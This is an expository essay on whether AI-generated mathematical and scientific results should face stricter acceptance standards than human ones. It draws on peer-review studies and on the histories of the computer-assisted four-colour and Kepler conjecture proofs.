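# Should machine-generated scientific results face stricter acceptance standards than human results?

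## What accepting a result involves, and what a stricter standard could mean

Mathematicians and scientists treat a result as established when they stop asking whether it is right and start building on it. Its acceptance standard is the set of conditions it has to meet before that happens. Until recently, almost every proposed result came from a person. AI systems now produce proofs, discoveries and data analyses faster than people can read them. A result is machine-generated if its substance came from a computer program or an AI system, whoever asked for it. Researchers disagree about whether such results should face a stricter acceptance standard than human ones.

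In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) imagine two identical papers, one written by a person without AI and the other entirely by an AI system. Both contain the same proof, so if it is correct in one paper, it is correct in the other. Any case for treating the papers differently has to rest on provenance, meaning who or what produced a result, and how.

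One of the two authors had already faced a similar case. In late September 2026, a journal asked him for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician, and while reading it he began to suspect that an AI system had written all of it. A note at the bottom disclosed help from AI but was too vague to settle the matter. He felt instinctively that the paper ought to meet different standards from one written without AI a year earlier, and doubts about its correctness did not explain his unease. Whether a theorem's origin affects its worth is a philosophical question. A referee, the expert whom a journal asks to assess a submission, also faces the practical question of how closely to check a proof that nobody yet knows is correct.

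### What referees check

The human standard for accepting a result in mathematics is lower than outsiders tend to assume. Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected about 100 technical referee reports for *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. Greiffenhagen's companion article, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, describes how senior experts at top journals first give "quick opinions" on whether a paper matters. The editor looks for someone to check the proofs only if these experts like the paper. Usually one person does the checking, because it takes so much effort that many editors see a second report as a waste. Interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours, though some remembered spending fifty hours on a paper, or six weeks.

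Referees look for the main structure of the argument, find the places where the difficulty must lie, and read those closely instead of checking every line. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because the hard part had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper with care and then "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Referees rarely find a fatal mistake; far more often they find a step they cannot follow and ask the author to fill it in.

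How closely a paper is read also depends on who wrote it. Greiffenhagen's editors said openly that they check a mathematician with a long record of sound work less closely than someone with a new PhD, and that an expert writing in an unfamiliar field gets a closer check. One of them thought the system would break down if every paper had to pass the same scrutiny. All of them placed the main responsibility for correctness on the author. Mathematicians therefore already apply different standards depending on who wrote a paper, which makes it harder to object to a different rule for AI simply because it would be different. The practice also has known problems. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found errors in his own papers years after publication. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, says the errors survived because nobody checks the hard technical arguments of a trusted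 author in detail.

Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately seeking mathematical truth*, was blunter: "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." Nathanson gave no count of such papers. He wrote that the typical referee reads the introduction and the theorem statements, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems fine. Greiffenhagen's interviews lean towards highly ranked journals, where editors expect more care, but several interviewees said much the same about lower-ranked ones.

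There is little data on how many errors get past review. Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, examined 84 reviews of published papers written by the algebraist George Bergman, an unusually careful reviewer. Bergman had found a serious error in 28 of the papers, and in 11 a stated result was wrong. These reviews come from one reader in one field and are not a random sample. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated scan of more than 65,000 papers from arXiv, where authors post work before review. The scan flagged errors in 6.1% of the category theory papers and 11.4% of the dynamical systems papers. These rates depend on which errors the program can detect and how often it raises a false alarm, so the true rates may be much higher or lower.

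Published corrections don't show how many errors the mathematical literature contains. According to Fukui's summary, Grcar's *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013) found that mathematics is not notably freer of error than other fields but publishes very few corrections. Lamport says Grcar acknowledged that few errors are ever reported this way. A paper without an erratum may be sound, or nobody may have read it closely.

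Editors still value refereeing because, as one told Greiffenhagen, it "adds a bit of certainty". More certainty comes later, when other mathematicians try to use the result and find out whether it holds. Journal publication is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. Fukui gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal; other mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and the community accepted it. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture passed refereeing and appeared in 2021 in the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, but the wider community has not accepted it.

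Compulsory refereeing is also recent. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) traces written referee reports to 1831, when William Whewell proposed them to the Royal Society in London. For more than a century afterwards, journals chose whether to use them. When the editor of *Physical Review* sent one of Einstein's papers to a referee in 1936, Einstein took offence and published it elsewhere. The journal made refereeing official policy for every paper only in the 1960s. *Nature* did so in 1973, and many commercial journals did so later still, Baldwin said in The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018). *In Referees We Trust?* (Baldwin, 2026) argues that institutions without referees did not look less reliable to their contemporaries, and that peer review became a mark of legitimacy during Cold War arguments over US research money. At many journals, a new rule for AI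 would change a practice that is about fifty years old.

### Where the machine comes in

Mathematics referees mostly read informal proofs, which are arguments written for people in ordinary mathematical prose. An informal proof omits steps that a trained reader can supply, because including them all would make the argument too long to follow. A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language so that a program can check it. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Epistemic Value of Proof*, describe a widely discussed "Standard View" on which an informal proof is in effect a sketch of a formal one.

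People and AI systems use proof assistants, such as Lean, to write and check formal proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step is valid. The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, the computer-readable version of the claim, so someone still has to confirm that this version matches what mathematicians meant. Fukui lists five things that an editor implicitly asks of a referee: whether the argument has gaps, whether the paper proves what it announces, whether the result matters, whether others can read and use it, and, through publication, who gets the credit. A proof assistant can be used to settle the first question and part of the second, but not the other three.

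Machines can contribute to a result in several ways, and each leaves people with something different to check. One way is to carry out a computation within a human argument. Fukui gives the four-colour theorem as an early example. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a limited list of cases, which a computer then checked because the job was too large to do by hand. The reduction was ordinary mathematics, but readers had to trust a program to have checked the cases correctly.

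An AI system may instead write the informal proof itself. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five open problems in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, and checked its proofs by reading them. Four were essentially correct. The fifth had the right structure, but it only sketched some parts and used some terms before defining them, so the authors had to reorganise it into a complete argument. Even in the good proofs, the model sometimes misattributed a theorem or called a step "immediate" when it still needed verifying. Human authors do that too, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that mistakes tend to occur in the steps an author finds obvious.

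A machine-checked proof is one that a program called a kernel has verified. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI system Claude. It consisted of about seventeen million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui recounts that within a day the organisations behind Lean and its main library had certified both the statement and the proof, although nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers.

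Kosmos, one of the AI systems that Acuaviva and Acuaviva survey, coordinates literature search, hypothesis generation and data analysis. No proof-checking kernel can verify its conclusions, because they depend on measurements and facts about the world as well as on reasoning.

The evidence for a machine-generated result can become stronger over time. In May 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted to know whether a counterexample in a ChatGPT-generated paper had a formal proof in Lean, and it did not. Less than a week later, a company called Logical Intelligence had used its own AI system to formalise the entire paper, according to a post by Buzzard that the link blog skybrian excerpts. This made the evidence for the paper much stronger, but under a rule based only on origin, the paper would face the same standard as before.

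### What "stricter" can mean

People who call for a stricter standard may want different things. Some want more evidence that the result is correct, such as a second referee, a formal proof, or an independent rerun of the analysis. Others want disclosure. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would have authors state what AI tools did for them, function by function, from literature search and counterexample search to proof repair and drafting. Disclosure helps a referee decide where to look, though it doesn't make a theorem more likely to be true. The note on the paper that troubled Hadari or Koberda was too vague to help a referee in this way.

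A further demand is that some person understand the work. Acuaviva and Acuaviva want authorship to stay with people who can explain a result, defend it, and correct it when necessary. Such understanding is separate from evidence that the result is correct. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and the certification did not depend on his mastering it.

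Finally, "stricter" can mean limiting the number of submissions. Hadari and Koberda report that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of mathematical problems. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed said a referee report takes eight to ten hours on average, so one report on each manuscript would take 5,600 to 7,000 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. Those editors were already complaining of "too many papers, not enough referees". A cap on submissions would protect referees' time even if every manuscript were correct, so the argument for a cap does not depend on AI systems being unreliable.

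A demand for more evidence can mean more checking or a higher required level of confidence, and the first doesn't imply the second. Suppose a journal wants to be 95% sure of a proof before accepting it, and one careful reading passes every correct proof and catches 60% of the wrong ones. If 90 of every 100 proofs by established authors are correct, one reading passes those 90 and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so a proof that passes is about 96% likely to be correct. If only 60 of every 100 proofs from an AI system are correct, a proof that passes one reading is about 79% likely to be correct, and the journal needs three independent readings to meet the same 95% requirement.

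Requiring 99% confidence in the AI system's proofs and 95% in everyone else's would be a different policy. It would take five readings and need a separate justification, such as that a wrong machine-generated result does more damage once people build on it. If the required confidence were the same for both, a system whose proofs were correct more often than people's would need less checking than people do. Referees roughly follow this fixed-confidence rule when they read a newcomer's paper more carefully than a famous author's.

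### Three answers

Equal treatment is the position that the same acceptance standard applies however a result was produced. Guo writes, "Correctness is judged by the same standard with or without AI assistance." Guo also says that AI output can be plausible and wrong, and wants repeated, adversarial and independent checking. One reason for equal treatment is that nobody can reliably infer hidden AI use from prose style, so evaluators should apply one baseline to every paper. Guo treats credit differently, and would subtract from a paper's merit whatever standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. A paper could therefore be accepted as correct but earn its author very little credit.

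Acuaviva and Acuaviva say that AI-assisted work should be "held to a high standard of exposition and verification", and that using AI increases the burden of responsibility on authors. Their reason is that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves. So they want authors to separate standard ingredients from new ones, give precise references and show where humans verified the work. This higher bar applies only to submitting a paper. They also hold that once people have responsibly verified a theorem, its mathematical value should not depend on how it was found.

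The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed that AI-generated mathematics meet a stronger standard than human work, an idea that members of the Category Theory Zulip (2025), an online forum, discussed in November 2025. One participant said the standard would be hard to apply because someone would have to decide whether a text was artificially generated. Another, Matteo Capucci, defended giving people extra trust because a human author has a life beyond the task, and that context steers the work and acts as a kind of guarantee. Capucci conceded that the same unspoken heuristics are behind many of the biases in science. Riehl, who edits a journal in a field of long and technical papers, writes in lecture slides that human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof. If that is right, mathematicians do part of the checking before submission, and an AI system that offers a proof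 whenever someone asks for one may skip it.

A contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025) liked the idea of a double standard for another reason: mathematicians' dislike of AI-written "proofs" might win support for proof assistants. This argument is about tactics, not how reliable the proofs are.

Any stricter standard that depends on a result's provenance is hard to apply because authors control what others know about that provenance. Acuaviva and Acuaviva point out that if the community gives theorems less credit because AI helped, and undisclosed help is hard to detect, authors who disclose it are at a disadvantage to those who don't. Extra checks that apply only to those who admit using AI would create the same incentive to hide it.

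A risk-based standard bases its requirements on the known ways a method fails, so the requirements may differ between methods. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, recommends a risk-based standard for automated techniques. A referee applying such a standard might spend little time on the logic of a machine-checked proof and a good deal on its formal statement. For an AI-written informal proof, the referee would focus on the citations and the steps marked "immediate".

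Under equal treatment, a referee who received only the AI-written copy of Hadari and Koberda's two papers would read it exactly as they would read the human one. Acuaviva and Acuaviva would expect its authors to have done more work before submitting it. Under a risk-based standard, the referee would check most closely where AI systems are known to make mistakes. But if both copies came with a machine-checked proof of the same formal statement, the referee would have no reason to check the logic of one more closely than the other.

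## The four-colour theorem: accepting a proof no one can check by hand

In 1976 mathematicians had to decide for the first time whether to accept a proof of a famous conjecture when nobody could check the proof without a computer. The conjecture, now called the four-colour theorem, was that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a stretch of border get different colours. Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour, and each country must be a single piece.

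Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the problem to Francis Guthrie, who noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough to colour the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. Tait published another proof in 1880, and Petersen pointed out a gap in it after eleven years, according to Thomas in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Human proofs of this theorem therefore had a poor record when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced theirs in July 1976.

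### How the proof works

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered one with as few countries as possible, a "minimal counterexample". Every map with fewer countries can then be coloured with four. Arthur Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every meeting point.

The proof needs a list of configurations, which are small clusters of neighbouring countries. The list is unavoidable if every map contains at least one cluster from it. A cluster is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it. An unavoidable list of reducible clusters proves the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain one of the clusters, which reducibility rules out.

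Both ideas go back to Kempe, who started from Euler's formula. A map with F countries (counting the surrounding sea), V meeting points and E borders satisfies F + V = E + 2. Three borders meet at each meeting point and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Substituting for V gives 6F − 2E = 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so 2E is also the total number of sides of all the countries. If we give each country with k sides the number 6 − k, these numbers add up to 6F − 2E, which is 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country has a positive number, so it has at most five sides and therefore at most five neighbours. For example, a cube has six four-sided faces, and each contributes 2 to the total of 12.

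Kempe's unavoidable list therefore consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five sides. A country with two or three sides is reducible because it can be removed, the smaller map coloured with four colours, and the country put back in a colour its neighbours don't use. A four-sided country is harder if its neighbours use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Kempe followed the chain of red and green countries from the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red for the country in the middle. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, and swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue. For five-sided countries Kempe made two swaps at once, and Heawood showed that this doesn't always work.

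Later mathematicians replaced the five-sided country with larger clusters. To prove that such lists were unavoidable, Heinrich Heesch invented a method that Haken named discharging. Wilson illustrates it with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904: a map with no two-, three- or four-sided countries must contain a five-sided country that touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Suppose such a map contains neither pair. Each country's number, 6 − k, acts as an electric charge, so five-sided countries have +1, six-sided ones 0, seven-sided ones −1, and so on. The charges total 12. Each five-sided country then gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides.

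The five-sided countries end with zero. A seven-sided country could end with a positive charge only if at least six of its seven neighbours had five sides. Two of those six would touch each other, which the assumption rules out. Larger countries start with more negative charge and stay negative for the same reason. No country ends with a positive charge, yet the total is still 12. This is impossible, so one of Wernicke's pairs must occur.

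Proving reducibility takes more work for larger clusters. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. If a minimal counterexample contained this diamond, the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours. The ring of six countries around the diamond can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe's swaps turn each of the other fifteen into one that does. Four colours would therefore be enough for the whole map, so it could not be a counterexample.

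Appel and Haken needed rings of up to 14 countries, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings. They estimated that checking the computer output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person about five years of full-time work. John Koch, a graduate student, wrote an efficient reducibility program, and the project used about 1,200 hours of computer time. The preprint listed 1,936 configurations. The published version had 1,482, because it left out repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones already on the list.

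Appel and Haken did the final discharging by hand. A program had done it in earlier versions, but late in 1975 they needed to change the procedure's structure, and rewriting the program would have been a huge job. The final procedure had 487 rules, which they and Haken's daughter Dorothea applied to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries with positive charge.

### Where the errors were

Five years earlier, in 1971, Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible in Birkhoff's way. Heesch recognised it from his own list of reducible configurations, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto asked for a new check, and 26 hours of computing showed that the configuration was not reducible, so the entry in Heesch's list was wrong and the proof failed.

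Appel and Haken's argument did not depend on any one configuration. If the computer couldn't show within a fixed time that a configuration was reducible, they replaced it with others. Before going public, they had their children check the work. Laurel Appel, then 13, spent a month on 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them slips that she corrected herself. Haken describes the rest in Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof*, quoted in *Kenneth and Laurel Appel, In Memoriam* (2013). Kenneth Appel recomputed about 50 configurations, and 12 failed. Haken replaced these with about 20 others, two of which also failed and took another day to fix. The repairs took five days in all, and Haken was impressed by their "incredible stability".

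*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives a general reason to share some of Haken's confidence. A misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but a local error is more likely to be repairable when the proof has a clear strategy for its main difficulties. Still, this argument applies only to errors that a replacement configuration can fix. A flaw in the discharging method itself could have affected the whole list.

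Appel and Haken submitted the proof to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* mainly so that they could suggest suitable referees. Even so, the journal's referee for reducibility was a rival, Frank Allaire, who had better reducibility methods and had expected to finish his own proof within months. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier going through the proof with him step by step and answering his queries. According to the Wikipedia article *Four color theorem*, different programs on different computers also confirmed the reducibility results. The discharging was checked only by people reading hundreds of pages of text and diagrams.

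The best-known error was in the discharging part of the proof. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, found it in 1981 while checking that part for his master's thesis. He had one year and got through about 40% of it. Haken took two weeks to correct the mistake. Rumours of a fatal flaw followed, and in 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to reply. They wrote that it was "a pity to spike a good rumor", explained the error and described their methods in detail. They also conceded that few mathematicians had read the papers closely. Their 1989 book corrected every error known by then and printed the pages previously available only on microfiche. Wilson reports that nobody has found a significant error apart from Schmidt's discovery, a drawing error in one configuration and some misprints.

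The hand-checked part was therefore the weaker one, although the record is incomplete. Schmidt found an error in the discharging, but that was the part he was checking, and he didn't finish. Many of the 800 mistakes Laurel Appel found came from copying computer output into readable form, and others came from the way the discharging results fed into the reducibility program, so checking the program alone would have missed both kinds.

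Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, reached a similar view when they tried to read the proof in 1993 and soon gave up. They thought the use of a computer might be "a necessary evil", but found it "more disturbing" that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant for human readers. Kenneth Appel's son Andrew Appel, in *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017*, repeats a story about a lecture Haken's son gave at Berkeley. Listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty, with better reason, could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

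### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

A proof is surveyable if a human mathematician can read it through and follow it. Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, counted surveyability among the features that make an argument a proof, along with being convincing and formalisable. He accepted that Appel and Haken's argument was convincing and could probably be formalised, but no mathematician had followed the reducibility part, or ever would. Mathematicians had only a report that a machine had run and given the right answer, and their reasons for believing it were empirical facts about hardware, programs and past performance. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly through something like an experiment, and that in accepting it they had changed what they meant by "proof".

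Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his results, but later he just announces them, and the Martians start to write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought a computer deserved more trust than Simon, but that this trust rested on evidence about computers, which no proof supplies.

Printing out the computation would not have helped. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes Haken telling a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full sequence of logical steps, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Haken distinguished that sequence from the demonstration that a person reads. People could follow the overall strategy and why a successful run would prove the theorem, but they could not follow the run itself.

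Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, replied that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. On Teller's view, surveying an argument is a way to find out whether it is a proof, and computers gave mathematicians another way without changing the concept of proof. Detlefsen and Luker (1980), in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, granted that the proof relied on empirical assumptions, for example that the program was sound and that the machine had run it correctly. But they denied that this was new, because a person who does a long calculation by hand also assumes that they followed the rules and copied the figures correctly.

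Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, compared relying on a computer with relying on testimony. Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not depend on evidence from the senses. Someone who learns a theorem from a competent colleague has to hear the words, but Burge held that hearing them only gives access to the claim, and that the justification comes from a general entitlement to accept what appears to come from a rational source, unless there is a reason for doubt. He argued that the same entitlement can apply to a computer's output, so a person could know a theorem a priori by relying on a machine. Secco and Pereira (2017) survey the dispute and describe how it also came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

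Detlefsen and Luker's reply fits the history best. Haken came to trust the hand-checked pages partly by seeing how many mistakes a month of reading turned up and how easily he and Appel could fix them. He needed this empirical evidence of human reliability for the part of the proof that contained no computer output. If relying on such evidence makes a proof an experiment, many long human proofs are experiments too.

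Teller is right that a correct derivation is a proof whether or not anyone can read it. That answers the question of what counts as a proof, but a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the theorem still has to ask how well the derivation was checked.

Burge's comparison fits how mathematicians cite theorems they have never checked, and makes it hard to dismiss knowledge gained from a computer as inferior in kind. It is less useful for setting an acceptance standard. The entitlement holds only when there is no reason for doubt, and after 1971 everyone working on the problem had a reason to doubt. They could remove that doubt only with more evidence, such as a rerun or an independent program. The comparison is also limited in practice, because Mayer could ask Appel to explain why a step held. Anyone with the program can repeat the calculation, but a list of reducible configurations contains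 no such explanation.

Tymoczko was right that confidence in the theorem rested partly on evidence about machines. But the theorem needed a stricter standard than a human proof of similar length only if the machine was less reliable than the people who would otherwise have done the checking. Thomas argued that it was more reliable, because the chance of a computer making the same error on every run, compiler and operating system was "infinitesimally small" compared with the chance of human error in that much case-checking. His comparison covers faults in the machine but not mistakes in the program's logic, which would produce the same wrong answer everywhere. Independently written programs matter because they can expose such mistakes.

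### The proofs of 1997 and 2005

Robertson, Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up on reading the 1976 proof and spent a year making their own, which they published in 1997. It followed the same general plan, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The most important change was that a computer could now check the discharging as well. They wrote that part in about 13,000 lines of a formal language, which a program could verify in minutes. A person could also read every line, which Robertson and colleagues estimated would take a few months, though Thomas admitted that he and his co-authors did not have the persistence to do it.

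They also released their programs and data. One of Thomas's students verified the reducibility results, another wrote his own version of the discharging check in a different programming language, and a student of Bojan Mohar wrote independent programs that confirmed both parts. Appel and Haken's discharging had never had such a complete second check. These checks still relied on compilers and hardware that nobody had proved correct, and Thomas conceded that checking a program is much harder than checking an ordinary proof of the same length. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) later proved the theorem with a different list of 2,822 configurations, so the result no longer depends on any one list. All the configurations in the new list are reducible by the direct method that works for Birkhoff's diamond.

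The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed a way to deal with the remaining doubt about programs in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wrote that a more convincing proof would need more use of the computer, "not less". He wanted a single program and a proof that if the program answered yes, the theorem was true. A proof checker could then verify that proof.

Georges Gonthier achieved something close to this in 2005, when he completed a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, based on the 1997 approach. Andrew Appel counts 141 lines that a reader has to take on trust. About 100 set out the properties of the real numbers, and about 40 lines of elementary topology define maps and colourings and state the theorem. Coq's kernel checked the rest, including the step from the computations to the theorem, which earlier readers had to verify for themselves.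 Fukui describes this as a shift of trust from special-purpose programs to a general logical kernel. Whether the kernel deserves that trust is a separate question that applies to many other proofs as well.

### Whether the bar was higher

The journal reviewed the proof in its usual way, but with unusual care. It chose two leading experts to referee the proof, and published it after they had read it, within eighteen months of the announcement. William Tutte, one of the best-known mathematicians in the field, endorsed the result almost at once.

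Other mathematicians were harder to satisfy. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in the summer of 1976, the audience gave what one observer called "polite applause", and several people said they hoped for a shorter proof or suspected an error in the printouts. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof now that the pair had settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means". He objected to the method, and would have done so even if every configuration was correct. Nearly two decades after the announcement, Robertson and colleagues wrote that the proof had still not been fully accepted.

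Some of this caution would have been reasonable for a human proof too, because earlier proofs of the theorem had turned out to be false and the new one was extremely long. But Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking and save their scepticism for surprising claims. Most people expected the four-colour theorem to be true, so its proof might have met less scepticism than it did.

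The classification of the finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is a useful comparison. Its original proof was human work, spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui no referee ever read the whole. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it with more than 1,200 pages. Nobody could survey either this proof or the four-colour proof in full. The four-colour proof had a known list of cases and its computations had been rerun, yet it met open resistance because of the computer, much of it aimed at the best-checked part of the proof.

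## The Kepler conjecture: from referees to a machine-checked proof

The next famous computer-assisted proof after the four-colour proof was of the Kepler conjecture. Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced in August 1998 that he and his former student Samuel Ferguson had proved it. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to twelve referees. Unlike the referees of the four-colour proof, they did not finish reading it, and after years of work they gave up without certifying it. Hales then organised a second proof, completed in 2014, that a computer could check down to the axioms.

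In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that equal balls fit together most tightly when stacked the way grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, called the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The conjecture is that no arrangement, however irregular, fills more. Infinitely many others fill the same fraction, because each flat layer can rest on the one below in either of two positions.

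The exact statement uses balls of radius 1 and the number n of their centres inside a sphere of radius r. When r is large, the balls fill roughly n/r³ of the sphere, because each ball has volume 4π/3 and the sphere has volume 4πr³/3. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) states that for every packing there is a number c such that n is at most πr³/√18 + cr² whenever r is at least 1. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for balls near the sphere's surface, and it shrinks to zero as the sphere grows.

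### Reducing the problem to a finite list

A packing has infinitely many balls, so a computer can't check every arrangement. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth suggested proving a bound for the surroundings of a single ball and adding up the results. Each ball has a cell, the region closer to its centre than to any other ball's. In the face-centred cubic packing every cell has volume √32, and the ball fills π/√18 of it.

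Some cells in a packing can be smaller than √32, so the conjecture can't be proved simply by showing that every cell is at least that large. Twelve balls can surround another so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills about 75.5% of the cell, as Jeffrey Lagarias explains in his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011). Regular dodecahedra can't fill space by themselves, so there has to be looser packing nearby. A proof must therefore count some of the extra volume in loose cells toward the tight ones.

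In *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales adds a correction, positive or negative, to the volume of each cell. Every corrected volume must be at least √32, and the corrections for all the balls inside a sphere of radius r must add up to no more than a fixed multiple of r². The number of balls grows like r³, so in a large sphere the corrections hardly affect the average, and the average cell volume can't be less than √32.

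Hales and Ferguson derived the corrections from a scoring function. They assigned each ball a "decomposition star", a shape that depends only on the balls whose centres are within a distance of 4, and gave each star a score. The higher the score, the smaller the corrected cell. The conjecture follows if no star scores more than about 0.443, the score in the face-centred cubic packing. This reduced a question about infinitely many balls to finding the maximum of a function of finitely many variables. Lagarias estimates that the problem still involves about 40 balls, and so about 120 coordinates, which is too many for a computer to handle directly.

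They therefore argued by contradiction, as Appel and Haken had. They supposed that some star scored too high and drew the balls around its centre as a network of points and lines. They proved that this network must meet many conditions, called a network that met them "tame", and used a program to list all the tame networks. The list had 5,128 entries, including some duplicates. Two of the networks come from packings that reach the maximum score without exceeding it, and Ferguson ruled out a third, especially awkward one in his thesis.

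The computer eliminated the rest with linear programs, which are optimisation problems whose constraints contain no squares, products or other nonlinear terms. The true constraints on distances and angles contain such terms, so Hales and Ferguson replaced them with looser linear ones. If the looser constraints have no solution, the original ones have none either. In a small example from Hales and colleagues, x + x² is at most 3 and x is at least 2. If we replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4, then x + y must be both at most 3 and at least 6, which is impossible. When the looser constraints did have a solution, the program split the problem into narrower cases and tried again. The whole proof used about 100,000 linear programs.

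The proof also relied on about a thousand inequalities, each in up to six variables, such as the six edge lengths of a tetrahedron. Testing sample points can't prove an inequality, and computers round numbers off. Interval arithmetic solves both problems by calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true values. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the simplest calculation puts x − arctan x between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't show that the difference is always positive. If the program splits the range at 1.5 and treats each half separately, the lower limits become 0.01 and 0.39, which proves that it is. Some of the inequalities would have needed an enormous number of splits, so Hales and Ferguson used sharper estimates based on derivatives.

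### Why twelve referees could not finish

Hales announced his proof in *Kepler conjecture* (1998), describing papers of "well over 250 pages" and more than three gigabytes of code and data. In *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) counted more than 50,000 lines of Hales's own programs in several languages. Ferguson had written another 137,000 lines of C, though many were copies of one another. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem used fewer than 3,000 lines.

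The programs were also hard to read. Hales and Ferguson had optimised them heavily for the slow computers of the time, often without explaining how. The code changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each change affected all the arithmetic that followed. Some of the calculations the proof relied on were difficult to find.

A referee would have had to check the 250 pages in the usual way and then confirm that each program calculated what the pages claimed. Only an omission from the list of networks could invalidate the proof, because the linear programs eliminate any extra networks later. A missing network might be a counterexample that nobody examined, and a faulty program would miss it again when rerun.

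The editors knew the job would be hard. According to Plus Magazine, the journal asked Hales for the paper, and its editor Robert MacPherson said the editors had hoped to build confidence in computer-assisted proofs. The journal had already accepted a shorter one in topology. MacPherson chose twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. Most of the reviewing took place over three years in a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

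The referees could not inspect all the code, so they ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions built into the programs. Every claim they checked in detail was essentially correct. But the editors of the journal that later published the full proof wrote that its many inequalities had "little internal structure", so checking some of them gave only limited assurance about the rest.

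In 2002 the panel reported that it was "99% certain" of the proof (quoted in Fukui) but could not check all the computations. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". He wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led them to a definite answer. The difficulty lay in the writing as well as the computations, because the papers read like a series of lab reports, with notation that changed from one to the next. Hales and Ferguson had not wanted to spend another year rewriting them.

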